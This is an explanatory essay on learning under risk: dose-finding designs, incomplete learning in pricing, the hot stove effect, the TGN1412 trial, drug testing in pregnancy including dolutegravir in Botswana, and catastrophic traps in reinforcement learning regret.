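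James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021) report in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models* that the CRM finds the MTD more often than 3+3. When they reanalysed a real trial using six different sets of initial guesses, each version gave fewer patients doses that were too weak or too toxic. But the CRM did not always do better in the trials Hinsley simulated in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, which had three doses and at most 18 patients. On average, 3+3 found the MTD in 46 percent of these trials and the CRM in 36 to 49 percent, depending on the initial guesses and group size.

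The defenders' evidence supports using the CRM instead of 3+3 in many trials, but it doesn't address Oron and Hoff's comparison with up-and-down designs. The choice between the CRM and an up-and-down design depends on whether doctors prefer a higher average number of patients at the MTD or a lower risk of a trial in which very few receive it.

### A seller who stops experimenting

A learner can also miss the best option even when it values information correctly. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao, 2012) describes a 1974 result by Rothschild about a seller choosing among a few prices without knowing how many customers would buy at each. Even if the seller makes the best possible trade-off between learning and earning, with later revenue counting for less than earlier revenue, it may settle permanently on a price that isn't the best one.

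For example, suppose every customer buys at $3. At $10, either half of them buy or nobody does, and the seller considers these two cases equally likely. A single sale at $10 would prove that half of them buy at that price, which makes it the better price because it earns $5 per customer on average. Each refusal makes this case less likely, and after two refusals its probability is only one in five.

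Suppose each customer's revenue counts for 10 percent less than the previous customer's. Trying $10 a third time would lose $2 on average on that customer. There is a 10 percent chance of a sale, which would let the seller earn $2 more from every later customer, worth $18 in total after discounting. The expected gain is $1.80, less than the $2 loss, so the seller returns to $3 for good. If half the customers would in fact buy at $10, the seller gives up on that price 25 percent of the time.

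A more patient seller makes this error less often. If revenue from each customer counts for 1 percent less than revenue from the previous one, the best strategy is to continue until six customers in a row have refused, which happens 1.6 percent of the time if half would buy. Both sellers are using strategies with the highest possible expected value, but either may never correct the error.

Tehrani and colleagues report that McLennan later found incomplete learning even when a seller could charge any price in a range. If two possible demand curves cross, sales at the crossing price are equally likely under both, so they give no evidence about which curve is true. Harrison and colleagues showed that a seller that always charges the price that looks best can get stuck at the crossing price. If the seller avoids prices at which the two curves are nearly equal, it soon learns which is true, and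 its total loss stays finite however long it sells. It may earn less on average than Rothschild's seller, but it avoids being permanently wrong about demand.

### The hot stove effect

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) discusses a related pattern that Denrell and James March named the hot stove effect in 2001. People tend to return to options that went well and avoid those that went badly. Further experience corrects the error if they overrate an option, but if they underrate it, they stop trying it and the error remains.

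Denrell shows that the bias arises even if people try a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it. Suppose an option's true average value is zero and single results typically vary by 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. On average, the ten extra results shrink a first average of +1 to about +0.17, while the single extra result shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −0.67. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59 percent of learners end up with a negative average.

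Even learners who correctly account for how many results they have seen can show this bias. Under Denrell's assumptions, most of them underestimate the option, and their beliefs are accurate on average only because a few overestimate it by a lot. The same asymmetry affects an MTD whose first patients happen to have DLTs. The trial may give that dose to no more patients, which would leave the estimate uncorrected, while a safer dose that looks too good keeps getting patients whose results can correct its estimate.

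### When ignorance is a mistake

Rothschild's seller may stay ignorant permanently without having made a mistake, because when it stopped testing, another trial would have cost more than the information was worth to it. Economists call this rational ignorance. A learner that never considers the value of information can end up just as ignorant even when a test would have been well worth running.

Mohammadi (2026), in *Learning to bid and bundle*, simulates such a mistake. An online florist can pay for search advertising but initially believes there is only a 2 percent chance that the ads would attract enough customers. A florist that acts on its current best estimate never advertises, so it never gets evidence about paid clicks. If advertising works, the florist loses more than half of its achievable revenue every season. Over 500 seasons, even a 2 percent chance of avoiding that loss is worth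 more than five seasons' revenue, far more than a brief test would cost. A florist that acts on a possibility drawn at random from its beliefs each season first advertises after 50 seasons on average. Drawing a new possibility in every selling period within the season reduces the wait to about three seasons.

In a clinical trial, the person who bears the burden of a test is usually not the one who benefits from it. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* traces the distinction between individual and collective ethics to Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz. The CRM follows individual ethics, whereas collective ethics can justify giving a patient a dose that looks slightly worse if later patients gain enough.

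The two principles can conflict in the trial that settled on dose 2. It takes on the order of 40 patients to tell whether the DLT rate at dose 3 is 20 or 32 percent. If it is 32 percent, treating those patients at dose 3 would cause about seven more DLTs than treating them at dose 2. That is probably too much harm to justify if only the trial's own patients count. But if 10,000 people later take the drug and dose 3 would help one more in every 100, 100 of them would miss a benefit if the trial stayed at dose 2.

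## A first human trial that began at an unsafe dose

Most of the methods described so far need a starting action that is known to be safe. Nobody can know that a dose is safe for humans before a drug's first human trial. Researchers estimate a safe first dose from animal and laboratory tests, and the estimate can be wrong. In March 2006 in London, the first dose of an antibody called TGN1412 put six healthy men in intensive care.

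TGN1412 is a monoclonal antibody, a manufactured protein that attaches to one specific target. It binds CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, which direct much of the immune response. The German company TeGenero hoped the antibody would mainly activate regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells. That could help people with diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue.

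### Six doses in an hour

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes the trial's plan. Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug developers, would treat four groups of eight healthy volunteers. In each group, six would receive TGN1412 and two a placebo. The dose would be 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight in the first group, then 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg. Parexel would observe each group for at least 14 days before treating the next, but wait only ten minutes between volunteers within a group.

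On 13 March, the first man received the antibody at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who later treated the men, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions. Even if the first man's headache began after only 50 minutes, four men had already received the antibody by then and the fifth was due.

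The men had a cytokine storm, a sudden release of the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. Blood pressure fell in all six within five hours, and after 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All six needed dialysis and two needed mechanical ventilation. All survived, though one developed patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, found that the manufacturer had made the antibody properly and that Parexel had followed the approved plan. According to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, a government expert group under Gordon Duff found no evidence of any cause other than the antibody's action on its intended target.

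In a letter on TeGenero's notepaper, an immunologist told the ethics committee that the risk of a cytokine storm was low but could not be completely excluded. Neither the committee nor the MHRA's medical assessor questioned the ten-minute gaps between volunteers.

### How the first dose came from monkeys

Developers often start from the highest dose that causes no observable harm in animals. Cynomolgus monkeys showed no signs of illness at any dose of TGN1412 up to 50 mg/kg. The usual calculation divides a monkey dose by about 3.1 to allow for the difference in body size, then by a safety factor of at least 10:

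50 / (3.1 × 10) ≈ 1.6 mg/kg

The trial's first dose of 0.1 mg/kg was 16 times lower than this and 500 times lower than the monkeys' dose, which made it cautious by the usual standard.

Such factors allow for people being more sensitive than monkeys, but they offer little protection if the monkeys can't have the dangerous reaction at all. Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016) explain in *From TGN1412 to TAB08* that the storm came from effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has met before. These cells carry CD28 in people but largely lose it in cynomolgus monkeys, so the antibody could not activate them in the monkeys. The monkeys would have stayed well whether or not the antibody was safe for people. More monkey tests of the same kind would not have helped, just as more data from the permitted actions would not help in Sridharan and Yoo's impossibility theorem.

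Tests on human blood cells were also misleading. T cells in body tissue receive weak signals from neighbouring cells. They lose these signals while circulating in the blood, and without them they don't release cytokines in response to the dissolved antibody. After the trial, Stebbings, Findlay and colleagues (2007) produced a striking release of cytokines from human blood cells by fixing the antibody to a surface. A later review, *Living in LALA land?*, adds that the reaction required the antibody's other end to bind to receptors, and that researchers seem to have underestimated these receptors' role.

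Levels of two cytokines in the monkeys rose about 9-fold at 5 mg/kg and 18-fold at 50 mg/kg, a hint of trouble that the investigators did not consider very important. The Royal Statistical Society's working party criticises TeGenero's documents for repeatedly treating the absence of a meaningful effect as permission to proceed. It proposes rating each experiment on how well it measures what it is supposed to measure and on how well its results carry over to people, with overall confidence no higher than the lower rating. A well-run monkey study of TGN1412 would score high on the first but low on the second.

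### Starting from the smallest expected effect

Another way to choose the first dose is to estimate the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, whether good or bad. For an antibody, researchers can estimate it from how strongly the antibody binds to human cells. In the simplest model, the share of target molecules that the antibody occupies is

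C / (C + K)

where C is its concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them.

Modelling published in 2008 suggested that 0.1 mg/kg would occupy 86 to 91 percent of the body's CD28 molecules, so the trial began close to the maximum possible effect. At 90 percent occupancy, C is nine times K. At 10 percent, it is one-ninth of K, which is 81 times lower. Assuming that concentration is proportional to dose, a 10 percent limit would have meant a first dose of about 0.0012 mg/kg instead of 0.1 mg/kg.

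Starting that low takes longer. If each group received twice the previous dose, the trial would need seven increases to reach 100 µg/kg, which would take about 14 weeks with 14 days between groups. The working party notes that tiny doses and tiny steps could remove almost all the risk but would add several years to each drug's development, a much longer delay than seven doublings would cause.

The lower dose might still have been unsafe, since the choice of 10 percent is a judgement and a powerful antibody might cause harm at low occupancy. The working party also warns that a biological drug may act differently, or even more strongly, at a lower dose. This uncertainty is a reason to treat one person first, however low the dose.

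### What waiting would have cost

The working party gives an example that shows the value of waiting. A researcher is 99 percent sure that a drug causes a side effect in 1 person in 1,000, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it does so in 80 people in 100. The first volunteer's risk is then

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.009

or 0.9 percent. If the first volunteer has a reaction, the probability that the drug is the dangerous kind rises from 1 to 89 percent, and the second volunteer's risk becomes 71 percent. If the first volunteer has no reaction, the second's risk falls to about 0.26 percent. Someone who receives the drug before the first result is known still faces the original 0.9 percent.

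If the drug is dangerous, giving it to six people at once harms 4.8 of them on average, while giving it to one person at a time and stopping at the first reaction harms only one.

Six reactions provide more information than one. At 95 percent confidence, six out of six imply that the antibody harms at least 61 percent of people at this dose, while one out of one implies only that it harms at least 5 percent. But the decision to stop doesn't depend on that difference. All six men on the antibody reacted and neither of the two on placebo did. A standard statistical test gives a 3.6 percent probability that chance alone would produce such a pattern. The working party points out that this hardly explains why everyone was certain that the drug was toxic. They were certain because the reactions came so soon after the infusions and because such reactions almost never follow a placebo, and both reasons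 would have applied after the first man's reaction alone.

Waiting one day between volunteers would have been enough in this case, because all six men had back pain within 95 minutes and low blood pressure within five hours. Treating them a day apart would have added five days per group to a trial that already had 14-day pauses between groups. The working party lists speed, cost, convenience and less variable measurements as the only apparent reasons for treating volunteers together.

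Faster blood tests could have shortened the wait. The median level of one inflammatory cytokine rose from about 3 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre within an hour of the infusion, but the samples went to an outside laboratory, so the doctors did not have the results when they needed them.

The trial could also have given the drug to fewer people at each dose without losing precision. The uncertainty of a comparison between drug and placebo depends on the sum of 1/n for the two groups, where n is the number of people in each. For six people on the drug and two on placebo, that is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. Three people on each gives 1/3 + 1/3, which is also 2/3. This assumes that each dose is compared only with the placebo given alongside it. The protocol planned to combine the placebo results from all doses, which is more precise but can mislead if conditions change from one dose to the next.

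In the bandit problems, a learner that avoids a risk usually loses information or reward. In this trial, giving the same infusions in the same order with longer pauses would have supported the same decision and harmed five fewer people. Longer pauses would not have protected the first volunteer, whose safety depended entirely on the choice of dose.

### The rules that followed

The working party recommended that researchers do the following before a first human trial:

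- justify the starting dose with numbers and state how uncertain it is;
- estimate the risk at each planned dose and give the estimate to volunteers, ethics committees and insurers;
- choose and justify an interval between one volunteer and the next;
- state how long safety-related laboratory results will take to arrive;
- use patients instead of healthy volunteers if the estimated risk is high.

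The working party also asked regulators to help companies share data on serious reactions. In *Design of dose-escalation trials* (Bailey, 2008), one of its members adds that waiting helps even when harm appears late, because doctors can then treat people who fall ill one at a time.

The report rejects using a lottery to make a trial look safer. Suppose that the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 10,000 and a drug's estimated risk is 1 in 5,000. If the researchers recruit two volunteers and draw lots to decide which one gets a placebo, each faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 before the draw. The lottery in Pacchiano and colleagues' bandit problem works the same way. But the draw doesn't change the expected number of people harmed, because one volunteer still takes the drug. The working party therefore suggests that society judge a trial by its expected number of serious side effects, and that volunteers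 separately judge the risk to themselves.

Duff's expert group made 22 recommendations. According to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*, the group said researchers in similar trials should give the first dose to only one person and allow enough time for reactions to develop before treating anyone else.

In a 2007 guideline, the European Medicines Agency told companies to calculate the first dose of a high-risk drug from the lowest dose expected to have an effect as well as from animal toxicity, and to use the lowest result unless they could justify a higher one. In comments published in EMEA (2007), one association of pharmacologists called the draft guideline very useful but wanted a clear, narrow definition of "high risk", because the label would trigger many additional studies and approvals.

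In January 2016, a volunteer died in a French trial of another drug, BIA 10-2474. *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, by Bird, Bailey and colleagues, compares that trial's protocol with what investigators later found. The problems they identify include the choice of doses, the interval between them and the rules for stopping, much as in the London trial. The agency revised its guideline in 2017, and the current version has applied since February 2018. It covers later dose increases as well as the first dose, and says that one person should normally receive a new dose before the rest of the group.

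### Testing the antibody again

All six men who received TGN1412 in the trial became critically ill. TeGenero later became insolvent, and development stopped. There was still more to learn about the drug, because the trial had tested only one dose, and that dose produced close to the maximum effect.

The question reopened when researchers found that keeping human blood cells tightly packed for two days restored the weak signals that T cells normally receive in tissue. The cells then responded to the dissolved antibody, so researchers could measure its effects at different doses without exposing anyone. Tyrsin and colleagues report that regulatory T cells responded to much lower doses than those that made effector memory cells release inflammatory cytokines. Adding corticosteroids, which suppress inflammation, eliminated the harmful reaction at high doses but left much of the desired one,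 so doctors would have a possible backup treatment if the dose proved too high.

A new owner, TheraMAB, renamed the antibody TAB08 and tested it in healthy volunteers. Tabares, Berr and colleagues (2014) published the results in *Human regulatory T cells are selectively activated by low‐dose application*. The first dose was 0.1 µg/kg, a thousandth of the dose in 2006, and the company raised it gradually to 7 µg/kg.

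| Dose | µg per kg of body weight |
|---|---|
| Highest dose given to the monkeys | 50,000 |
| First human dose by the usual calculation | 1,600 |
| First group in 2006 | 100 |
| Dose occupying about 10 percent of CD28 | 1 to 2 |
| Volunteers in the later trial | 0.1 to 7 |

No volunteer released inflammatory cytokines. At the highest doses, every volunteer briefly released interleukin-10, a cytokine typical of regulatory T cells, which suggests that the antibody was working as intended.

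TheraMAB then treated 18 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Some had brief fevers, but Tyrsin and colleagues describe the side effects as acceptable. Most patients improved by at least 20 percent, a standard threshold. The evidence of benefit is weaker than the evidence of safety at these doses, because arthritis symptoms vary and patients may improve for other reasons. Tyrsin and colleagues say the result needs confirmation in a double-blind trial. Six of the paper's seven authors worked for or advised TheraMAB.

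The laboratory test and the small steps each made up for a weakness in the other. Without the test, researchers would have had little reason to expect a useful dose below the harmful one, and so little justification for exposing more volunteers. But earlier laboratory tests had been wrong about this antibody, so starting at 0.1 µg/kg limited the harm if the new test was wrong too.

These trials did not show at what dose between 7 and 100 µg/kg the dangerous reaction begins in people. If the low doses work, not knowing this does no harm, because no patient will need a higher dose.

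## Medicines in pregnancy after exclusion from trials

Many women need medicines while they are pregnant, whereas nobody has to take a high dose of TGN1412. Drug companies usually leave pregnant women out of the trials they run before a drug goes on sale. Once regulators have approved the drug for adults, doctors may prescribe it in pregnancy unless there is a clear reason not to. The exclusion protects the few women and fetuses who would have been in a trial, but many more are then exposed to the drug, or to the untreated illness, with little evidence about the effects of either.

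### Thalidomide and the rules that followed

This caution goes back largely to thalidomide, which doctors in Europe prescribed for morning sickness from 1956 to 1962. Animal studies had found no danger to the fetus, but about one in six exposed children had severe limb defects. *Sins of Omission* (Bilinski, Emanuel and Ciaranello, 2025) estimates that about 8,000 infants were affected, of whom 3,000 died shortly after birth.

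All of this harm occurred outside careful trials in pregnancy. Women took thalidomide as an ordinary medicine when few systems existed to detect its effects on their babies. Bilinski and colleagues calculate that if 50 pregnant women had taken it in a trial, about eight of their children would have had limb defects, and the chance of at least two cases would have been over 99 percent. Such defects otherwise occur in about one birth in 50,000, so two cases would have been alarming. If regulators had then kept the drug off the market, about 7,992 of the 8,000 infants would have escaped harm. Doctors who treated a few women at a time could have stopped even sooner, since the chance of at least one affected child among the first ten is 84 percent.

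After thalidomide, US law began to require evidence that a drug is safe and effective before a company may sell it, but not evidence from pregnant women. According to the US National Academies' *Advancing Clinical Research with Pregnant and Lactating Populations* (2024), the FDA recommended in 1977 that early trials exclude women who could become pregnant. In 1993, the FDA dropped that advice and Congress required medical research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women. Neither change required trials to include pregnant women, and companies kept excluding them.

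### What doctors and patients don't know

About 90 percent of pregnant women in the United States take medicine, and 70 percent take a prescription drug. More than 40 percent of US pregnancies are unintended, so many women take drugs in the first weeks before they know they are pregnant.

For most drugs, the size of the risk in pregnancy is unknown. *Specialty grand challenge editorial innovative approaches for pharmacoepidemiologic research in pregnancy* (Gerbier and Panchaud, 2023) cites an estimate that nearly 98 percent of the drugs the FDA approved from 2000 to 2010 have an "undetermined" risk of causing birth defects. The uncertainty can last for decades. *Developmental Toxicity Studies* reports that fewer than 10 percent of drugs approved from 1980 to 2010 have enough data to determine the risk to a fetus, although the oldest had been on sale for 30 years by the end of that period.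 Among newer drugs, approved from 2010 to 2019, only 11 percent had any human data from pregnancy. According to BMJ Group's *Including pregnant and breastfeeding women in clinical trials*, pregnant women took part in about 1.1 percent of the trials that companies submitted for approval from 2019 to 2023.

The right dose is often unknown too. In pregnancy, blood volume rises by about 1.5 litres and the kidneys remove most drugs faster, so the usual dose may be too low. If it is, the fetus is exposed to a drug that isn't fully treating the mother.

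In most of the earlier cases, the learner could fall back on a baseline action known to be safe, but a pregnant woman with a serious illness may not have one. The National Academies quote a woman with rheumatoid arthritis whose doctors told her to stop her medicines during her second pregnancy. By the third trimester, the doctors thought the uncontrolled inflammation was more dangerous to the baby than the drugs, and she restarted one of them based on very limited data.

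### Four cases in 426 births

In 2016, Botswana became the first African country to make dolutegravir part of its standard first treatment for adults with HIV. Dolutegravir suppresses the virus more effectively than efavirenz, the drug it replaced, and has fewer side effects. But there were almost no data on babies whose mothers were taking it at conception.

Botswana already had a way to collect such data. In 2014, researchers had started the Tsepamo study to check the safety of efavirenz, which had caused malformations in monkeys. Midwives at eight hospitals examined every baby, including stillborn ones. Research assistants photographed major abnormalities if the mother agreed, and a geneticist reviewed the photographs without knowing which drugs she had taken. Despite the monkey results, efavirenz turned out not to increase the risk in people. Animal tests had made the opposite error with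 thalidomide, failing to detect its danger.

The study looks for neural tube defects, in which the brain or spine does not form properly. These defects arise within about 28 days of conception, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. A trial that enrolled women only after a positive pregnancy test would usually start too late to measure this risk.

In spring 2018, the World Health Organization (WHO) was planning to recommend dolutegravir for most people with HIV, and the Tsepamo researchers agreed to analyse their data early. *Neural-Tube Defects with Dolutegravir Treatment from the Time of Conception* (Zash, Makhema and Shapiro, 2018) reported four neural-tube defects among 426 babies whose mothers had been taking dolutegravir at conception (0.94 percent), compared with 14 among 11,300 babies whose mothers had been taking other HIV drugs (0.12 percent).

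At the rate for the other drugs, 426 births would produce about half a case on average, and the chance of four or more would be about 1 in 500. That is a strong reason to investigate, but researchers who monitor many drugs and many kinds of defect will occasionally find such a cluster by chance. The 95 percent interval for the true rate was also wide, from 0.37 to 2.4 percent. Zash and colleagues called the result a potential early signal and said they needed more data.

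### A warning that made it harder to learn more

Regulators in Europe and the United States issued safety warnings about dolutegravir in May 2018. According to Aidsmap's *Dolutegravir safety in pregnancy*, the WHO said that women of childbearing age could take efavirenz instead, and in July it advised that women with reliable contraception could use dolutegravir. Botswana advised women who wanted to become pregnant to avoid the drug. Many countries refused to offer it to women of childbearing age.

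If every woman had followed this advice, almost no other babies would have been conceived while their mothers were taking dolutegravir, and the estimate of 0.94 percent might never have changed, as in the hot stove effect. Because of the signal, a new HIV trial, *AntiRetroviral Therapy In Second-line*, also required women who could become pregnant to use contraception. Its investigators planned to withdraw any who became pregnant but still follow them up.

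The Tsepamo researchers could continue because many women had conceived before the advice changed and had not yet given birth. They planned their next analysis around these births and expanded the study from eight hospitals to 18, raising its coverage from about 45 to 72 percent of the country's births. The table combines the first report with figures from Zash, Holmes and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Tube Defects and Antiretroviral Treatment Regimens in Botswana*, and Clayden (2022), in *Dolutegravir no longer linked to higher risk of neural tube defects*.

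| Births up to | Babies exposed to dolutegravir at conception | Neural tube defects | Rate | Rate with other HIV drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 426 | 4 | 0.94% | 0.12% |
| March 2019 | 1,683 | 5 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| March 2021 | 5,860 | 9 | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| March 2022 | 9,460 | 10 | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Even the last rate includes the four cases that caused the alarm. Among the later births alone, there were six cases in 9,034, or 0.07 percent, about the same as among women without HIV. *Strengthening the evidence*, a study from Eswatini, also shows no increase, with a rate of 0.08 percent among 4,902 women who were taking dolutegravir before they conceived, the same as among women without HIV.

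### What the delay cost

In July 2019, 14 months after the warning, the WHO recommended dolutegravir for all adults with HIV, including women who might become pregnant. The estimated risk was still about 3 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for other HIV drugs.

Many women did not get the drug during those months or for some time afterwards. Aidsmap's *Large disparities in dolutegravir uptake persist between men and women* describes a study of patients in low- and middle-income countries. Among people aged 16 to 49 who were starting treatment, 20 percent of the women received dolutegravir, compared with 57 percent of the men. By March 2020, the figures were 29 and 58 percent. Romo and Patel (2022) report no such gap among people aged 50 or older, which suggests that fear of birth defects caused the gap.

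In four countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, the gap between women and men had nearly closed among people starting HIV treatment after the WHO's reversal. But *Persistent sex disparities in access to dolutegravir-based antiretroviral therapy* (Fonseca, Ranadive and colleagues, 2025) found that women under 50 already taking other HIV drugs still switched to dolutegravir at a rate about 21 percent lower than men of the same age.

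Bilinski and colleagues estimate how many deaths this caused worldwide over five years. Their figure comes from multiplying the number of women aged 15 to 49 on HIV treatment, the share who missed out on dolutegravir, and the reduction in each woman's risk of death:

14,000,000 × 0.262 × 0.00088 ≈ 3,228

The estimate assumes that the gap in one survey applied everywhere, and Bilinski and colleagues describe their results as illustrations rather than precise estimates.

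The first warning was reasonable given the evidence available in 2018. Based on Bilinski and colleagues' figures, 1,000 women with HIV would have about 350 pregnancies in five years. Giving them all dolutegravir would have prevented about one death among the women and, if the first risk estimate had been right, caused about three additional neural tube defects. With the 2019 estimate, the number of additional defects falls to about 0.7, and with the 2022 estimate, to zero. This comparison leaves out other benefits, such as fewer HIV infections among babies and partners.

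It also averages over women in very different situations. A woman who was not going to conceive would have benefited from dolutegravir with no risk to a child, so refusing it to all women of childbearing age was much harder to justify than warning those who planned a pregnancy. Mofenson, Pozniak and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing responses to drug safety signals in pregnancy*, report that women living with HIV strongly defended their right to decide for themselves whether to take the drug.

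### What trials and birth records can each find out

An ordinary trial would have been too small to settle the question about neural tube defects. The usual US standard for HIV drugs is data on 200 pregnancies exposed in the first trimester, which is enough to detect a doubling of the overall rate of birth defects from about 3 percent. But Bilinski and colleagues calculate that a trial with 200 women in each group would have had less than a 1 percent chance of detecting a rise in neural tube defects to 1 percent. With 1,000 women in each group, the chance would have been 83 percent.

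A small trial with no cases would not have been very reassuring either. If none of 200 babies had a defect, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, above the rate that caused the alarm. According to Mofenson and colleagues, ruling out even a tripling of the risk, from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, takes at least 2,000 pregnancies with exposure from around conception.

Hospitals that record every birth can collect such numbers, but only after a drug is in general use. Two years after Botswana changed its standard treatment, the Tsepamo study had only 426 relevant births, partly because patients who were doing well on older drugs did not switch. By then, women around the world had taken dolutegravir in about 22,800 pregnancies, according to Bilinski and colleagues. The Botswana count included fewer than 2 percent of these. By early 2019, the main international registry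 and eight smaller studies had added fewer than 500 pregnancies with exposure around conception. Most of the women therefore took whatever risk there was without their outcomes being studied.

Records of actual use are also harder to interpret. A randomised trial assigns drugs by chance, so the groups tend to be similar in other ways. In Botswana, the first women to receive dolutegravir were mainly new to HIV treatment, while others had been on efavirenz for years. Any difference between the two groups that affected their babies could look like an effect of the drug, a problem called confounding.

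Zash, Diseko and colleagues (2023) found neural tube defects in 0.53 percent of babies conceived on dolutegravir in 2017 and 0.09 percent of those conceived later (*Neural Tube Defects and Major External Structural Abnormalities by Antiretroviral Treatment Regimen*). Known risk factors such as the mother's age, weight and diabetes were about equally common in both periods. The researchers could not tell whether the high rate in 2017 was due to chance, an unmeasured difference between the first women to get the drug and later ones, or an environmental factor, such as a shortage of folate, that made the drug more dangerous that year.

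Regulators' databases of side effects are weaker still. Doctors and patients report a case after something has gone wrong, so nobody knows how many women took the drug without any problem. Four reports could mean four cases in 400 pregnancies or four in 40,000.

Trials are better at answering questions about dose, common complications and how well a drug works. Fonseca and colleagues cite a 2021 randomised trial in which women started HIV treatment during pregnancy. By delivery, dolutegravir had suppressed the virus better than efavirenz, and the women who took dolutegravir had the fewest adverse pregnancy outcomes.

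### The case for exclusion

A fetus can't consent to research, and a birth defect may last a lifetime. Parents often have to accept risks to a child to treat an illness, but a trial exposes the child to risk partly for the benefit of other people. Even Brown University School of Public Health's *Excluding pregnant and nursing people from clinical trials causes more harm* (2025), a summary of Bilinski and colleagues' work, acknowledges this moral dilemma. Many drugs also fail in early trials, so including pregnant women in those trials would expose some fetuses to drugs that never reach the market.

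The chance that a drug will fail is a reason to delay studies in pregnant women, but not to exclude them until after approval. Mofenson and colleagues propose small studies in pregnancy once trials in other adults have found a suitable dose and ruled out substantial safety problems. Where possible, these studies could enrol women who need treatment anyway and would otherwise take the drug with less monitoring.

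The argument about consent applies to ordinary treatment as well, since the children whom thalidomide injured had not consented to anything either. Anne Lyerly, a bioethicist and obstetrician, makes a similar point in Undark's *Why Are So Few Drugs Tested for Safety in Pregnancy?* (2020), saying that exclusion moves the risk from research studies to the doctor's office. Bilinski and colleagues measure the size of this shift with the ratio

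[expected harms in ordinary use before anyone detects the danger] / [expected harms in a trial]

For dolutegravir, the ratio of pregnancies in ordinary use (22,800) to pregnancies in a large trial (1,000) is about 23. The risk per pregnancy cancels out, so the ratio does not depend on how harmful the drug is. The estimated ratio for thalidomide is at least 192.

The ratio applies only if women will take the drug whether or not anyone has tested it. If doctors avoid an untested drug in pregnancy, the lack of testing does little harm when an older drug works just as well, but avoiding the drug can cause harm when no good alternative exists. Companies left pregnant women out of the first trials of COVID-19 vaccines, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not recommend vaccination in pregnancy until August 2021. Bilinski and colleagues estimate that 71 maternal deaths and 139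 stillbirths in the United States from March to November 2021 would not have happened if pregnant women had been vaccinated at the same rate as other women of their age and state.

Bilinski and colleagues selected these three products as well-known cases, so the benefit of testing a typical drug in pregnancy is probably smaller. Someone could accept the figures and still believe that injuring eight children in a trial is worse than failing to prevent thousands of injuries outside it. But that is an argument about who is allowed to cause harm, and anyone who makes it has given up the claim that exclusion keeps children as a group safer.

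### Lawsuits and the draft international guideline

Companies and hospitals also fear lawsuits. A jury may be especially sympathetic to an injured child who never chose the risk, and the damages could be large. Congress asked the National Academies to study this fear. In 2024, their committee found no reported US case since 1962 about a pregnant woman's participation in a clinical trial, but many about pregnant women's use of drugs already on the market. The committee concluded that testing those drugs in pregnancy before they were sold might have avoided some of that liability.

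The lack of court cases about trials is weak evidence that trials are legally safe, because so few have included pregnant women. The committee acknowledged this. It also expected the Supreme Court's 2022 Dobbs decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, to increase the legal risk of including them. Companies may also have a legal reason not to study their drugs in pregnancy. If a marketed drug injures a child, the manufacturer can argue that it did not know of the danger and had no duty to find out, since the FDA does not require tests in pregnancy.

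The committee recommended that the FDA tell companies to begin studies in pregnancy by the end of phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, if they expect pregnant women to use the drug. It also proposed letting researchers spend federal grants on insurance that compensates injured participants without requiring proof of fault.

Regulators are working on a common guideline through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets international standards for testing medicines. The ICH set up an expert group in June 2023 and endorsed a draft, *Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E21, in May 2025. Public consultation in Europe ran until that September. As of late 2026, E21 is still a draft, and the final version is not expected until early 2028, according to *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*.

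## Mistakes that cannot be undone and a mentor who can be asked

Botswana could reverse its advice on dolutegravir once researchers had counted more births, but a spacecraft that fires the wrong thruster may be lost for good, whatever its software learns from the error. When one mistake can end the whole run, exploring without a safety rule may do far more harm than the information is worth.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example. A learner has two actions. One earns 1 unit each round the learner takes it. The other leads to a trap, a state in which every action earns nothing forever. The learner doesn't know which action is which, so its first choice is a guess. Over 1,000 rounds it loses about 500 units on average, and over 10,000 rounds about 5,000. For every algorithm, this loss, called regret, grows in proportion to the number of rounds in at least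 one of the two possible cases.

### How ordinary guarantees avoid the problem

Most regret guarantees exclude this example by assumption. In the basic bandit problem, no round can lose more than 1 unit and no action affects later rounds, so a few bad trials hardly matter in a run of a million. For tasks with several steps, researchers usually assume that the learner can recover from any state, or that someone returns it to the start after each attempt.

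Another approach compares the learner's performance with the best it could still achieve from its current position. A learner in a trap then counts as optimal, because no other action would earn more. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret by this measure, across a wide enough range of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Small risks add up quickly when a learner repeats them. If each round has a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is

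0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent. The chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000. For a 95 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, the risk per round has to be about 0.005 percent.

A learner with a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds is doing well by the usual standard, since its average loss is only 0.01 per round. If those losses were probabilities of catastrophe, its chance of surviving would be at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The total risk therefore has to shrink as well as the average.

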